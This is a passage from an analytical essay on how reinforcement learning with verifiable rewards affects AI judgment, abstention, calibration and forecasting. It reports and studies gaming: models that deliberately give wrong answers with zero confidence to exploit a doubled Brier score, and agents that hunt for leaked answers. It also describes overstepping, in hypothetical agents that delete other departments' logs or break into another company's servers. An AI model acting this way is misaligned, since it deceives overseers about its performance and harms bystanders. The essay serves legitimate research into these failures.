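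Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining and very few problems about liars. That's a reasonable guess, but they didn't examine the pretraining data. Some of the apparent gain in mathematics also probably doesn't come from better mathematical ability. In their study, the model's MATH500 score rose during training from about 40% to between 58% and 66%, but Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% for the same model before any further training. The most likely explanation is that the model in Yang's study first had to learn to present its answers in a form the checker could read.

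If the guess about pretraining is right, the outlook for judgment depends on whether it is more like mathematics or the islanders. There is a lot of text about decisions and their results, but much of it was written in hindsight. The author of an accident report knows which of a hundred warnings mattered, whereas an agent has to pick out that warning before the accident. The text also contains plenty of bad advice, and a reward for correct code would not make a model draw on the good advice instead.

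Knowledge can also stay in a model without affecting what it does. In the invented example above, the model keeps its knowledge that people often ask before they act, but training stops it from asking. If questioned about the hospital, it might give an excellent answer about permission even though it never requests permission itself.

The order of training matters as well. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score dropped from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they reversed the order, the science score reached 40.8%. Yin and colleagues found a smaller drop when they trained a model on chat requests and then on mathematics, with its AlpacaEval score falling from 61.2 to 52.2. A developer who taught a model some judgment and then finished with a long run of RLVR might weaken that judgment. Mixing the subjects usually helped. In Yang's experiments, a model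 trained on mathematics, science and logic together did better at science and logic than models trained on either one alone, and lost only about 2 points in mathematics.

### What long tasks punish

Short exercises do little to train a model to think ahead, because a badly written function fails one exercise and doesn't affect the next. In a task that takes several hours, an early mistake can ruin everything that comes later. An agent that deletes a file it will need in an hour, or builds on a design that can't work, will fail the final test, so the verifier penalizes the mistake without having to identify it.

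Developers have a strong commercial incentive to train models on long tasks, because they want agents that can work for longer without help. If each step of a 200-step task carries a 1% chance of a mistake that spoils the result, an agent will finish successfully only 13% of the time. If better foresight reduces that chance to 0.1%, it will succeed 82% of the time. Training on such tasks should therefore reward keeping backups, testing assumptions early and noticing when a plan has gone wrong. These are elements of judgment, and they could well be useful outside the tasks on which a model learned them.

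But the reward penalizes only harm that spoils the task. Suppose the agent at the hospital runs out of disk space halfway through a long job. It could delete its own earlier results or another department's logs. An agent with foresight would keep its own results because it needs them for the final step. If nobody checks the logs until the following month, deleting them doesn't lower the agent's reward, and the agent may even finish sooner than one that stopped to ask. Any other damage that appears after the test has run also leaves the reward unchanged.

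Long tasks could therefore teach an agent a lot about the consequences of its actions while also teaching it to disregard how they affect other people. Of the two agents that crashed the server, this training would tend to correct the one that didn't know what its actions would do, but not the one that didn't care.

A developer could respond by adding the other department to the exercise, with tests that fail if its logs disappear. That would work for the harms someone thought to include. None of the experiments above tested whether such training would carry over to a general concern for bystanders or merely teach the agent which files to leave alone.

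### The bet on general problem-solving

According to Patel's essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, the leading AI companies are betting that gains on verifiable tasks will carry over strongly to other skills. They expect a model that practises millions of these tasks in thousands of environments to acquire general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended project for weeks despite mistakes and ambiguity. People who take this view think that weaknesses in today's models will disappear with enough training, as many supposedly fundamental problems in language processing did. They can point out that models now handle longer and more ambitious coding work than they used to.

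Patel calls it an open empirical question whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to judgment. His test case is whether a model with endless practice on such tasks would be a better guide to Texas politics in 1948 than the instincts of Lyndon Johnson, who was running for the Senate. The experiments with small models can't settle this, because they used thousands of problems from only one or two subjects, and the companies are betting on a far greater variety.

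Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in an interview that models can get worse when they work with very long texts if they were trained on shorter ones. Patel infers that skills learned on short tasks may not extend to long ones, let alone to building a business from nothing, though he admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. He probably is, because Amodei was describing a mismatch in text length, which a company could reduce by training on longer texts. That mismatch has little bearing on whether a model that plans well for an hour would plan well for a year.

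Patel's own forecast for the end of 2027 doesn't require gains to carry over as far as politics. He thinks RLVR is producing agents competent enough to be sent into real jobs, where they could keep learning from experience. A user might give the agent a thumbs up after a week's work, and the underlying model would then absorb what the agent had learned. This would supply the real-world feedback that exercises lack. The problem with long tasks would remain, however, because the person giving the thumbs up may never hear about the deleted logs.

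Anthropic and the philosopher Toby Ord disagree about how far present trends will go. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic describes handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. It argues that this trend, if it continues far enough, leads to a system that can design and develop its successor by itself. Anthropic says such a system doesn't exist yet and isn't inevitable, but could arrive before most institutions are ready for it. Ord, interviewed by Robert Wiblin, says this kind of self-improvement probably won't cause an explosion in AI ability, and that human-level general AI could easily be more than a decade away. He still considers an explosion credible enough to prepare for, and favours a moratorium on superintelligence.

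Their disagreement bears on judgment because a system that designs its successor has to decide which experiments are worth running and write the code for them. If skill at coding also brings that judgment, Anthropic's trend faces fewer obstacles. Ord's guess that reinforcement learning produces depth without breadth suggests that it doesn't, but neither position is a measurement of carry-over.

Anthropic has tried to measure something close to judgment. The newsletter writer saanyaojha describes an internal test built from 129 moments in real research sessions when a human researcher had gone somewhat off course. Several Claude models saw each session up to that point and proposed a next step, and a separate judge compared each proposal with what the human had done. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview 64% of the time in April 2026.

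That is evidence, though not very strong, of improving judgment about research in models that had a great deal of training on checkable tasks. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points. Anthropic chose moments when the human had done poorly, and the judge was itself a Claude model, which might rate ideas that resemble its own more highly. The improvement also may not come from carry-over, because newer models differ from older ones in pretraining and every other stage of training.

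The test also covers only the kind of judgment that long tasks would be expected to reward, which is choosing steps that make the project more likely to succeed. To test other kinds of judgment, researchers would have to collect cases where the best step for the project would have harmed someone outside it, and check whether newer models are any more likely to stop.

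## What a pass-or-fail reward leaves out

If gains on checkable tasks carry over only weakly, RLVR leaves judgment roughly as it was. But it might also damage judgment, making a model worse at deciding whether to act. Damage is easiest to look for in abstention, which means declining to answer or act when the model lacks sufficient information or authority. Abstention is only a small part of judgment, but researchers can measure it by asking questions that have no answer.

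### Why guessing pays

Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and a model has a 10% chance of guessing the answer to a question. A guess has an expected reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better, as it would be at any chance above zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under this kind of grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. They compare the model to a student who bluffs on an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

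GRPO trains the model to follow this incentive. A model might attempt the question eight times, guessing four times and admitting ignorance four times. About two-thirds of the time, no guess is right, so every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing. When one guess is right, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven attempts get −0.38 each. In total, the four guesses gain 1.51 and the four admissions of ignorance lose 1.51. Admitting ignorance can never earn a higher advantage than guessing, because it scores 0 and no guess can score lower.

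A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a mistake costs *c* and the chance of being right is *p*, answering is better than abstaining when

$$p-c(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes it worth answering when the chance of being right is above 50%, and a penalty of 9 makes it worth answering above 90%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which evaluates assistants that look up answers in a collection of documents, uses a penalty of 4, for a threshold of 80%. Partial credit for abstaining also sets a threshold. If "I don't know" earns 0.3 and a wrong answer earns 0, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding moderate credit for abstaining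 to RLVR on mathematics problems significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Someone still has to choose the penalty, and that takes judgment because a wrong answer does far more harm in a hospital than in a pub quiz. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the problem and the user. They suggest stating a threshold in each question instead, such as "answer only if you are more than 90% confident". This could teach a model to act on its confidence, but someone else would still set the threshold.

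Standard GRPO also weakens steep penalties, for the same reason that it gives too little weight to rare break-ins at the hospital. A penalty of 99 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than 99% likely to be right, but a model that is right 95% of the time could still learn to answer.

### What happens to "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether models learn to guess. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems, rewarding correct answers. Then they gave the models unanswerable questions and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know.

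One question is a solvable puzzle with a condition removed. In the original, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. Without the words "starting with 1", the puzzle has many solutions. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

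All four models refused less often after training, on both mathematical and factual questions. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. This is direct evidence that training did damage, because the researchers compared the same models before and after. But the models were not good at abstaining even before training.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests a wider range of questions, with 20 datasets covering missing details, false premises, outdated information and questions nobody can answer. For example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models were 24% worse at abstaining on average, and worse even on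 mathematics and science.

That figure is weaker evidence about RLVR than it looks, because both reasoning models had learned by imitating other models' written reasoning. The benchmark's more relevant test used versions of Tülu 3 saved after each stage of training. The RLVR stage made abstention worse, but the sharp drop on questions with missing details came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, so verifiable rewards can't be the only cause.

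Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice benchmark, R1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly than V3 (83.4% against 77.5%) but refused fewer of the unanswerable ones (9.1% against 31.2%). R1 also refused less often on the two other benchmarks, by 6 and 8 points. The two models differ in several stages of training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of RLVR either.

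When a model answers an unanswerable question, it has often detected that the question can't be answered. Kirichenko and her co-authors found that reasoning models expressed doubt while working and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that such models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what information was missing. They then kept reasoning, even though the prompt had told them that information might be missing and that they should stop if it was. A larger reasoning budget doesn't reliably help. It made one of the models in AbstentionBench more accurate, but its abstention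 either didn't improve or got worse.

These models behave more like the agent that foresaw the server crash and went ahead than the one that didn't foresee it. We would expect a pass-or-fail reward to produce this behavior, because noticing the gap earns no reward unless the model can still reach a correct answer. The behavior also fits Cheng and colleagues' theory that training suppresses strategies that don't earn rewards.

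### Teaching models to abstain again

Shi and his co-authors repaired most of the damage by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table compares ordinary RLVR with this version, in percent. Accuracy fell most on AMC 2023, a high-school competition.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
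|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 57 → 47 |

The smallest model barely improved until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. The other three relearned to refuse, and did so far more often than before any training.

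All the answerable questions in the evaluation were mathematical, so the results on factual questions may not show that a habit learned in mathematics carries over to other subjects. A model that had learned to refuse anything unlike a solvable mathematics problem would also score close to 100% on unanswerable factual questions, but it would refuse the answerable ones too. The result would be much more convincing if the same models still answered ordinary factual questions.

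Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on examples of abstention, then trained it with GRPO on a mix of questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. For unanswerable questions, the model received a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also identified what was missing. For answerable questions, it received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for refusing. They also tried smaller penalties for refusing, and training without unanswerable questions.

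| Version | Answerable: correct (%) | Answerable: refused (%) | Unanswerable: refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| No penalty for refusing | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| Penalty of 1 (Abstain-R1) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 |

Suppose the model answers 60% of answerable questions correctly and can always say what is missing from unanswerable ones. Without the penalty, refusing has the higher expected reward when the chance that a question is unanswerable exceeds 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. A penalty of 1 raises that threshold to 1.6/2.6, or about 62%. The model should therefore refuse fewer questions, both answerable and unanswerable, and it did.

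The 3-billion-parameter model already had much of the ability to abstain before training. Showing the untrained model five worked examples, including an unanswerable one, raised its refusals of unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 59.2%. Training also produced smaller gains on unfamiliar material. On Abstain-QA, which was not used in training, refusals of unanswerable questions rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%.

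Tsvilodub and her co-authors tried a more elaborate reward, which also penalized reasoning that continued after the model had identified what information was missing. They compared it with a reward for accuracy alone and with one that penalized length. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and all three rewards counted abstaining on those as correct. All three improved abstention. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 2 points with the reward for accuracy alone, 3 with the new reward, and 9 with the length penalty. The new reward's main advantage was shortening the reasoning by 44%. Including questions on which abstaining was the right answer was apparently enough to improve abstention.

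These repairs teach a model to recognize defective questions, but not its own limits. Suppose a model is certain that a question has an answer but has only a 10% chance of finding it. Shi's reward gives it 0 for refusing and Liang's gives it −1, so under both it should still guess. The hospital's agent was in this position when it used software it didn't know. There was an answer to whether the server would crash, but the agent needed to realize that it didn't know enough to give one.

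### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, deal with this by asking the model to state its confidence along with each answer. They subtract a Brier score from the usual reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that states confidence *q* therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If its true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is

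$$p\big[1-(1-q)^2\big]-(1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq-q^2 \;=\; p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last term disappears only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. With a 60% chance, it can expect 0.36 if it says 60%, 0.20 if it claims certainty and 0.11 if it says 10%. When it states its true chance, its expected reward is *p*², which grows with *p*, so it still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were the Brier score alone, the model could earn a perfect score by giving absurd answers and reporting zero confidence in them.

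The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two-thirds of the examples, they had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs. They tested the model on that task and six others. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0.37 means the two differed by 37 percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task (%) | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks (%) | Calibration error, other tasks |
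|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Pass-or-fail reward with Brier score | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

Training with the Brier score nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On the other tasks it halved the error, but confidence was still off by 21 points.

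The table also indicates how much harm the ordinary reward does. The model was badly overconfident before training. RLVR reduced its calibration error on the trained task, probably because its accuracy rose closer to its confidence, but increased the error somewhat on other tasks, from 0.40 to 0.46.

Weighting the Brier score too heavily relative to correctness can encourage reward hacking. If the Brier score counts double, an honest model's expected reward is *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. On a question that hard, the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns a reward of 0.

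Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models do learn this trick. With the doubled Brier score, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell to almost zero, compared with 39% to 53% under a reward for correctness alone. When paragraphs were removed from questions, its accuracy dropped from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones, which suggests that it was choosing which questions to get wrong. On a third dataset, accuracy changed little. With the Brier score at its normal weight, accuracy mostly stayed close to that of the model rewarded only for correctness, which was the most overconfident of those designed to resist this kind of hacking.

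Most of the measured damage to abstention and calibration therefore comes from what developers choose to reward and from training sets in which every question has an answer, not from verifiability. A program can check for "I don't know" as easily as for a number, and anyone with an answer key can compute a Brier score. Other parts of judgment are harder to fix this way. Shi and his co-authors knew which questions were unanswerable because they had made them so, although a manual check found that about 13% of a sample weren't properly unanswerable. Nobody has a comparable answer key for whether an agent should have tested a live server.

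### Paying for the work that can be measured

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a similar problem in their 1991 economics paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, but the employer can measure only some of them. If putting effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into another, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which may lead them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

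Suppose a hospital technician works 40 hours a week. Confirming a software flaw takes two hours and is worth $500 to the hospital. Spending 20 hours a week checking who depends on each server prevents one $10,000 outage, and further checking adds nothing. On a fixed salary, the technician divides the week evenly, confirms ten flaws and prevents the outage, for a total value of $15,000. When the hospital introduces a bonus for each confirmed flaw, the technician confirms 20 flaws and stops checking who depends on the servers. The measured output doubles, but the total value falls to $10,000. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than a bonus when important work can't be measured, even if the rest is easy to measure.

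The mechanism depends on the tasks competing for effort. If confirming flaws also taught the technician which servers mattered, a bonus might improve both kinds of work. A language model in training doesn't get tired or have limited working hours to divide between tasks, so it isn't obvious that skill and judgment compete in this way.

The experiments suggest that they mostly don't compete for ability. Abstain-R1 improved at both answering and abstaining, and the model trained with a Brier score became far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Abstain-R1's accuracy on answerable questions was 10 points lower than that of the version trained without unanswerable ones, but it also wrongly chose to abstain on 20% of the answerable questions. If it would have got half of those right, the abstentions account for the entire difference.

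Training does have some real limits. Each unanswerable problem takes the place of one that could have taught the model mathematics, and in Shi's experiment one model's accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% when half the problems were unanswerable. Attempts also have a maximum length, so tokens spent thinking about consequences can't go toward the task. But a shortage of tokens doesn't explain the failures to abstain, since models noticed early that information was missing and had plenty of tokens left to say so.

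Holmström and Milgrom's model fits the developers better than it fits the language models. A company has limited engineers and computing power, and benchmark scores work much like a bonus. Kalai and his co-authors examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A model that expresses its uncertainty will score lower there than an otherwise identical model that guesses. Kalai's group wants the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because adding a few separate tests of honesty would leave most of the incentive to guess in place. A company could ignore the benchmarks, as Holmström and Milgrom's conclusion might suggest, but its customers would still compare the scores.

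### Harm that the verifier doesn't score

Reward hacking and harmful side effects are different failures. The script at the hospital passes an agent that retrieves a test record from the database. An agent that found a copy of the record in the script's files could pass without confirming the flaw, which would be reward hacking. An agent that confirms the flaw on the live server has completed the intended task, but it harms patients, which the script doesn't check for. A better script might catch the first agent, but it would pass the second unless it also checked which server the agent used.

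As with the deleted logs, the reward penalizes a side effect only if it makes the agent fail. This is worrying when a harmful method helps the agent pass. Suppose the agent has a time limit and makes eight attempts. All four that use the live server finish in time, but only two of the four that build a copy do. Each pass gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73, so the advantages total +2.31 for the attempts that use the live server and −2.31 for those that build a copy. The reward has favoured the dangerous method, although nobody intended it and no attempt cheated.

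An agent can also cheat and harm outsiders at the same time. Suppose a developer tests its agents' hacking skills, and they break into another company's servers because they expect to find the developer's scoring method there. They would be trying to score well without doing the task, and the score wouldn't reflect the harm to the company. A long, well-organized attack would show that the agents could plan, but not whether they knew the company was real. If they thought it was part of the test, a better understanding of their situation might have stopped them. If they knew it was real, they gave the harm too little weight, and better foresight might only have made the attack more effective.

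## Forecasting, where foresight can be scored

Forecasting is the strongest counterexample to the claim that a program can't check judgment. Elections end and courts announce rulings, so a program can compare a prediction with what happened. When a model states a probability, its reward can be based on its Brier score. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

### Training on a future that has already happened

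A developer who has a model predict next year's events must wait a year to score the predictions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) avoids the wait by using events that happened after the date of the model's latest training text. The model doesn't know how these events turned out, but the developer can look up the results.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, describe a version of this procedure:

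1. Choose a past date after the model's knowledge ends, and collect only news published by then.
2. Write a yes-or-no question about an event that was due to be settled after that date.
3. Have a second model, which can read later news, determine what happened. It never sees the forecasts.
4. Have the model in training read the earlier news, reason about the question and state a probability. Repeat this four times.
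5. Score each forecast against the outcome, subtract the group's mean score, and make the reasoning behind the better forecasts more probable.

Suppose the event happened and the four forecasts were 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If the reward is minus the Brier score, the rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04. Their mean is −0.30, so the advantages are −0.34, −0.06, +0.14 and +0.26. (*Future-as-Label* uses a logarithmic score instead, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.) The update favours the 80% forecast, even though 40% may have been the most sensible estimate at the time. Over thousands of questions, this luck should mostly cancel out.

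The procedure removes the delay. It also needs only one outcome to score all four attempts, because a forecast doesn't normally change the event.

The supply of questions is limited, however. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that a question loses most of its value once a model may already know the answer, so models with more recent knowledge need newer questions. Developers also can't reuse the same questions many times. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) showed their model each question only once, because repeating questions taught it the answers.

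In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) waited for the outcomes, but only for a day. Each evening their system asked 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The following evening it looked up the results and updated the model. Over five days of observation, the system discarded about 36% of the questions because no answer was available by then.

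### How the answers leak in

Training on past events works only if the model can't see what happened later, which is hard to guarantee when it searches the web. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter for pages published before a chosen date, using 393 already settled questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41% a page revealed the answer. This can happen, for example, when websites update old articles without changing the date or show links to newer stories beside them. Forecasts based on leak-free pages had a Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for forecasts based on pages with serious leaks (lower is better).

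The ranking of search results can hint at later events even when every page was written before them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6" limited to articles from before 2020. The search engine still ranked material about the United States highly, apparently because its algorithm reflects what the phrase came to mean after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A filter that checks each page for later information can't fix this.

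The model may also have learned the outcome in training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore information from after a certain date doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent.

The choice of questions can leak information too. Suppose that in June a developer keeps only the already settled questions from a set asking whether something will happen by December. Most of the answers will be yes, because a question can be settled as yes as soon as the event happens, but usually can't be settled as no until the deadline passes. In their 2025 test, Turtel and his co-authors avoided this by using only questions whose original deadline had passed.

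Leaked answers make a model look better than it is during testing, but they may be worse during training, because they reward the model for finding them. An agent could learn to search for pages that reveal the answer, which would be reward hacking and would not help it forecast events that haven't happened yet.

Developers therefore combine several defences. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) filters search results by date, has a language model check their content, cuts off data series at the forecast date and blocks websites that publish the outcomes. *Curating the Future* and *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) each use a fixed collection of news articles instead of the live web.

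Strict filters can also leave a model with very little to read. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to estimate, on 11 June 2026, the probability that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The filter blocked pages it tried to open, and some of the agent's notes treated the 2024 election as still to come. The agent answered 20%, and the correct answer was no, so it got an excellent Brier score of 0.04. Lee and colleagues warn that the simple rewards in forecasting let a model do well on a yes-or-no question without reasoning properly.

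### How much the training helps

In 2025, Turtel and his co-authors trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 program-generated questions and 10,000 from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price therefore serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. They gave the model headlines they had collected, whereas Afifi's group and Ye's group trained agents that searched for their own evidence. Ye's agent also forecast each event on several dates before its outcome was settled.

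The Brier scores in the table aren't comparable between rows because the questions differ. The AlphaBet scores also add up the errors on every possible answer, so they can be as high as 2.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Training questions | Test questions | Before training | After training | Other scores on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | 14 billion | about 110,000 | 1,265 | 0.215 | 0.190 | OpenAI's o1 0.202; market 0.151 |
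| *Future-as-Label* | 32 billion | 5,120 | 293 | 0.247 | 0.179 | Untrained Qwen model with 235 billion parameters 0.211 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 35 billion (3 billion active at a time) | 2,113 | 265 | above 0.254 | 0.254 | Claude Opus 4.5 0.256; market 0.189 |
| Ye and colleagues, Forecast-Dojo test | 106 billion (12 billion active) | 1,028 | 230 | 0.731 | 0.626 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.624; equal odds 0.771 |
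| Ye and colleagues, FutureX test | Same model | Same questions | 343 | 0.612 | 0.528 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.497; equal odds 0.680 |

Every model in the table improved with training, but none beat the crowd where the researchers compared them. Ye's agent also did worse than the crowd on Forecast-Dojo, by a different measure.

*Future-as-Label* reports the most impressive gain, a 27% better Brier score after training. Calibration error also fell by more than half, from 0.22 to 0.10. But the model's Brier score before training was 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time, so it had a lot of room to improve.

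Afifi and colleagues' small model beat Claude Opus 4.5 by only 0.002 on 265 questions, a result they emphasize but which could easily be chance. Both models would have done better by always answering 50%. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out any on which the market was nearly certain, and the models couldn't see the market price. When they could see it, all of them scored between 0.186 and 0.215, so seeing the price helped much more than training did. Training more clearly improved calibration, where the error fell from 0.185 to 0.128.

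Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved, and in some cases a trained model outperformed GPT-5.4 with web search on a separate set of questions. But the agents could visit prediction markets, so they may partly have learned to look up the crowd's estimate.

Some of the researchers have a financial interest in these results. Three of the 2025 study's five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, as do all four *Future-as-Label* authors, and the company promotes its own tools for building forecasting models with this method. Afifi's group works at the firm Future Principle. Ye and colleagues, from Georgia Tech and Amazon, also found substantial gains, so the evidence for the basic result doesn't come from just one company.

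Ye's group also investigated what their model had learned. They took the articles that the model had found before and after training, and had both versions forecast from each set without searching further. Given the same articles, the trained version had a Brier score about 0.06 better. The articles it had found were also more useful, but they improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. With no articles, the trained version still did 0.035 better, which is more than half of the 0.06 improvement. This suggests that the model had largely learned to state more sensible probabilities.

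That is still an improvement in judgment, since knowing how sure to be is part of it, but it may not carry over far. Ye and colleagues also trained their base model with OpenForecaster, the method from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, which supplies articles instead of teaching the model to search. When they let the trained model search for itself, it made fewer tool calls, including searches, than the base model (8.3 per forecast against 12.4). Its score improved on FutureX but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on Forecast-Dojo, where lower is better. The gains carried over only in part, even though forecasting from supplied articles is very similar to forecasting from one's own research.

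### Why GRPO makes forecasters overconfident

The usual version of GRPO is poorly suited to forecasting because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. For example, suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a group of eight forecasts contains four of 80% and four of 100%. The table shows the advantage of the 100% forecasts when the reward is the negative Brier score.

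| Outcome | Chance | Advantage after subtracting the mean | Advantage after also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 80% | +0.02 | +1 |
| It doesn't happen | 20% | −0.18 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.02 | +0.6 |

A forecast that claims certainty scores slightly better than an honest one when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't. Subtracting the mean reward preserves that difference, so on average training favours the honest forecast. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the small gain and the large loss the same size, and training then favours certainty because the event usually happens. The same division gave rare break-ins too little weight at the hospital.

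Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed the effect in two experiments in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. In the first, a very simple model had to learn the probabilities of 20 types of random event. Standard GRPO taught it to answer 99% for every event with a true probability above one half and 1% for every event below that. In the second, they used results from real experiments to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether disabling or altering a gene would strongly affect a particular feature of a cell.

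| Algorithm | Calibration error, random events | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67 |

RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. In these experiments, neither RLOO nor PPO divided by the standard deviation, and both produced well-calibrated forecasts. All four algorithms were about equally accurate at predicting which outcome was more likely, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

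The effect also appears in forecasts of world events. In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, 39% of the forecasts made with standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. The model gave a probability of zero that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during an appearance with the French president. Without the division, only 8% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes drifted into Chinese or gibberish. Ye and colleagues also found that the division made the probabilities less accurate, but it didn't significantly change how often the model's top choice was right. They proved that with more than two possible outcomes, the division can cause overconfidence, but it can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

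This overconfidence comes from the division step in one algorithm, which developers can leave out, so it is no reason to think that verifiable rewards must produce overconfident models. But a company that trained models to forecast uncertain events with its standard method for mathematics could easily make their estimates of risk worse.

### AI against the best human forecasters

AI forecasting has improved quickly. In the summer of 2024, according to Lee and colleagues, the best language models did about as well on the ForecastBench test as the combined forecasts of ordinary people. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, did much better. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a large forecasting platform, still found its professional forecasters ahead of AI, but projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027.

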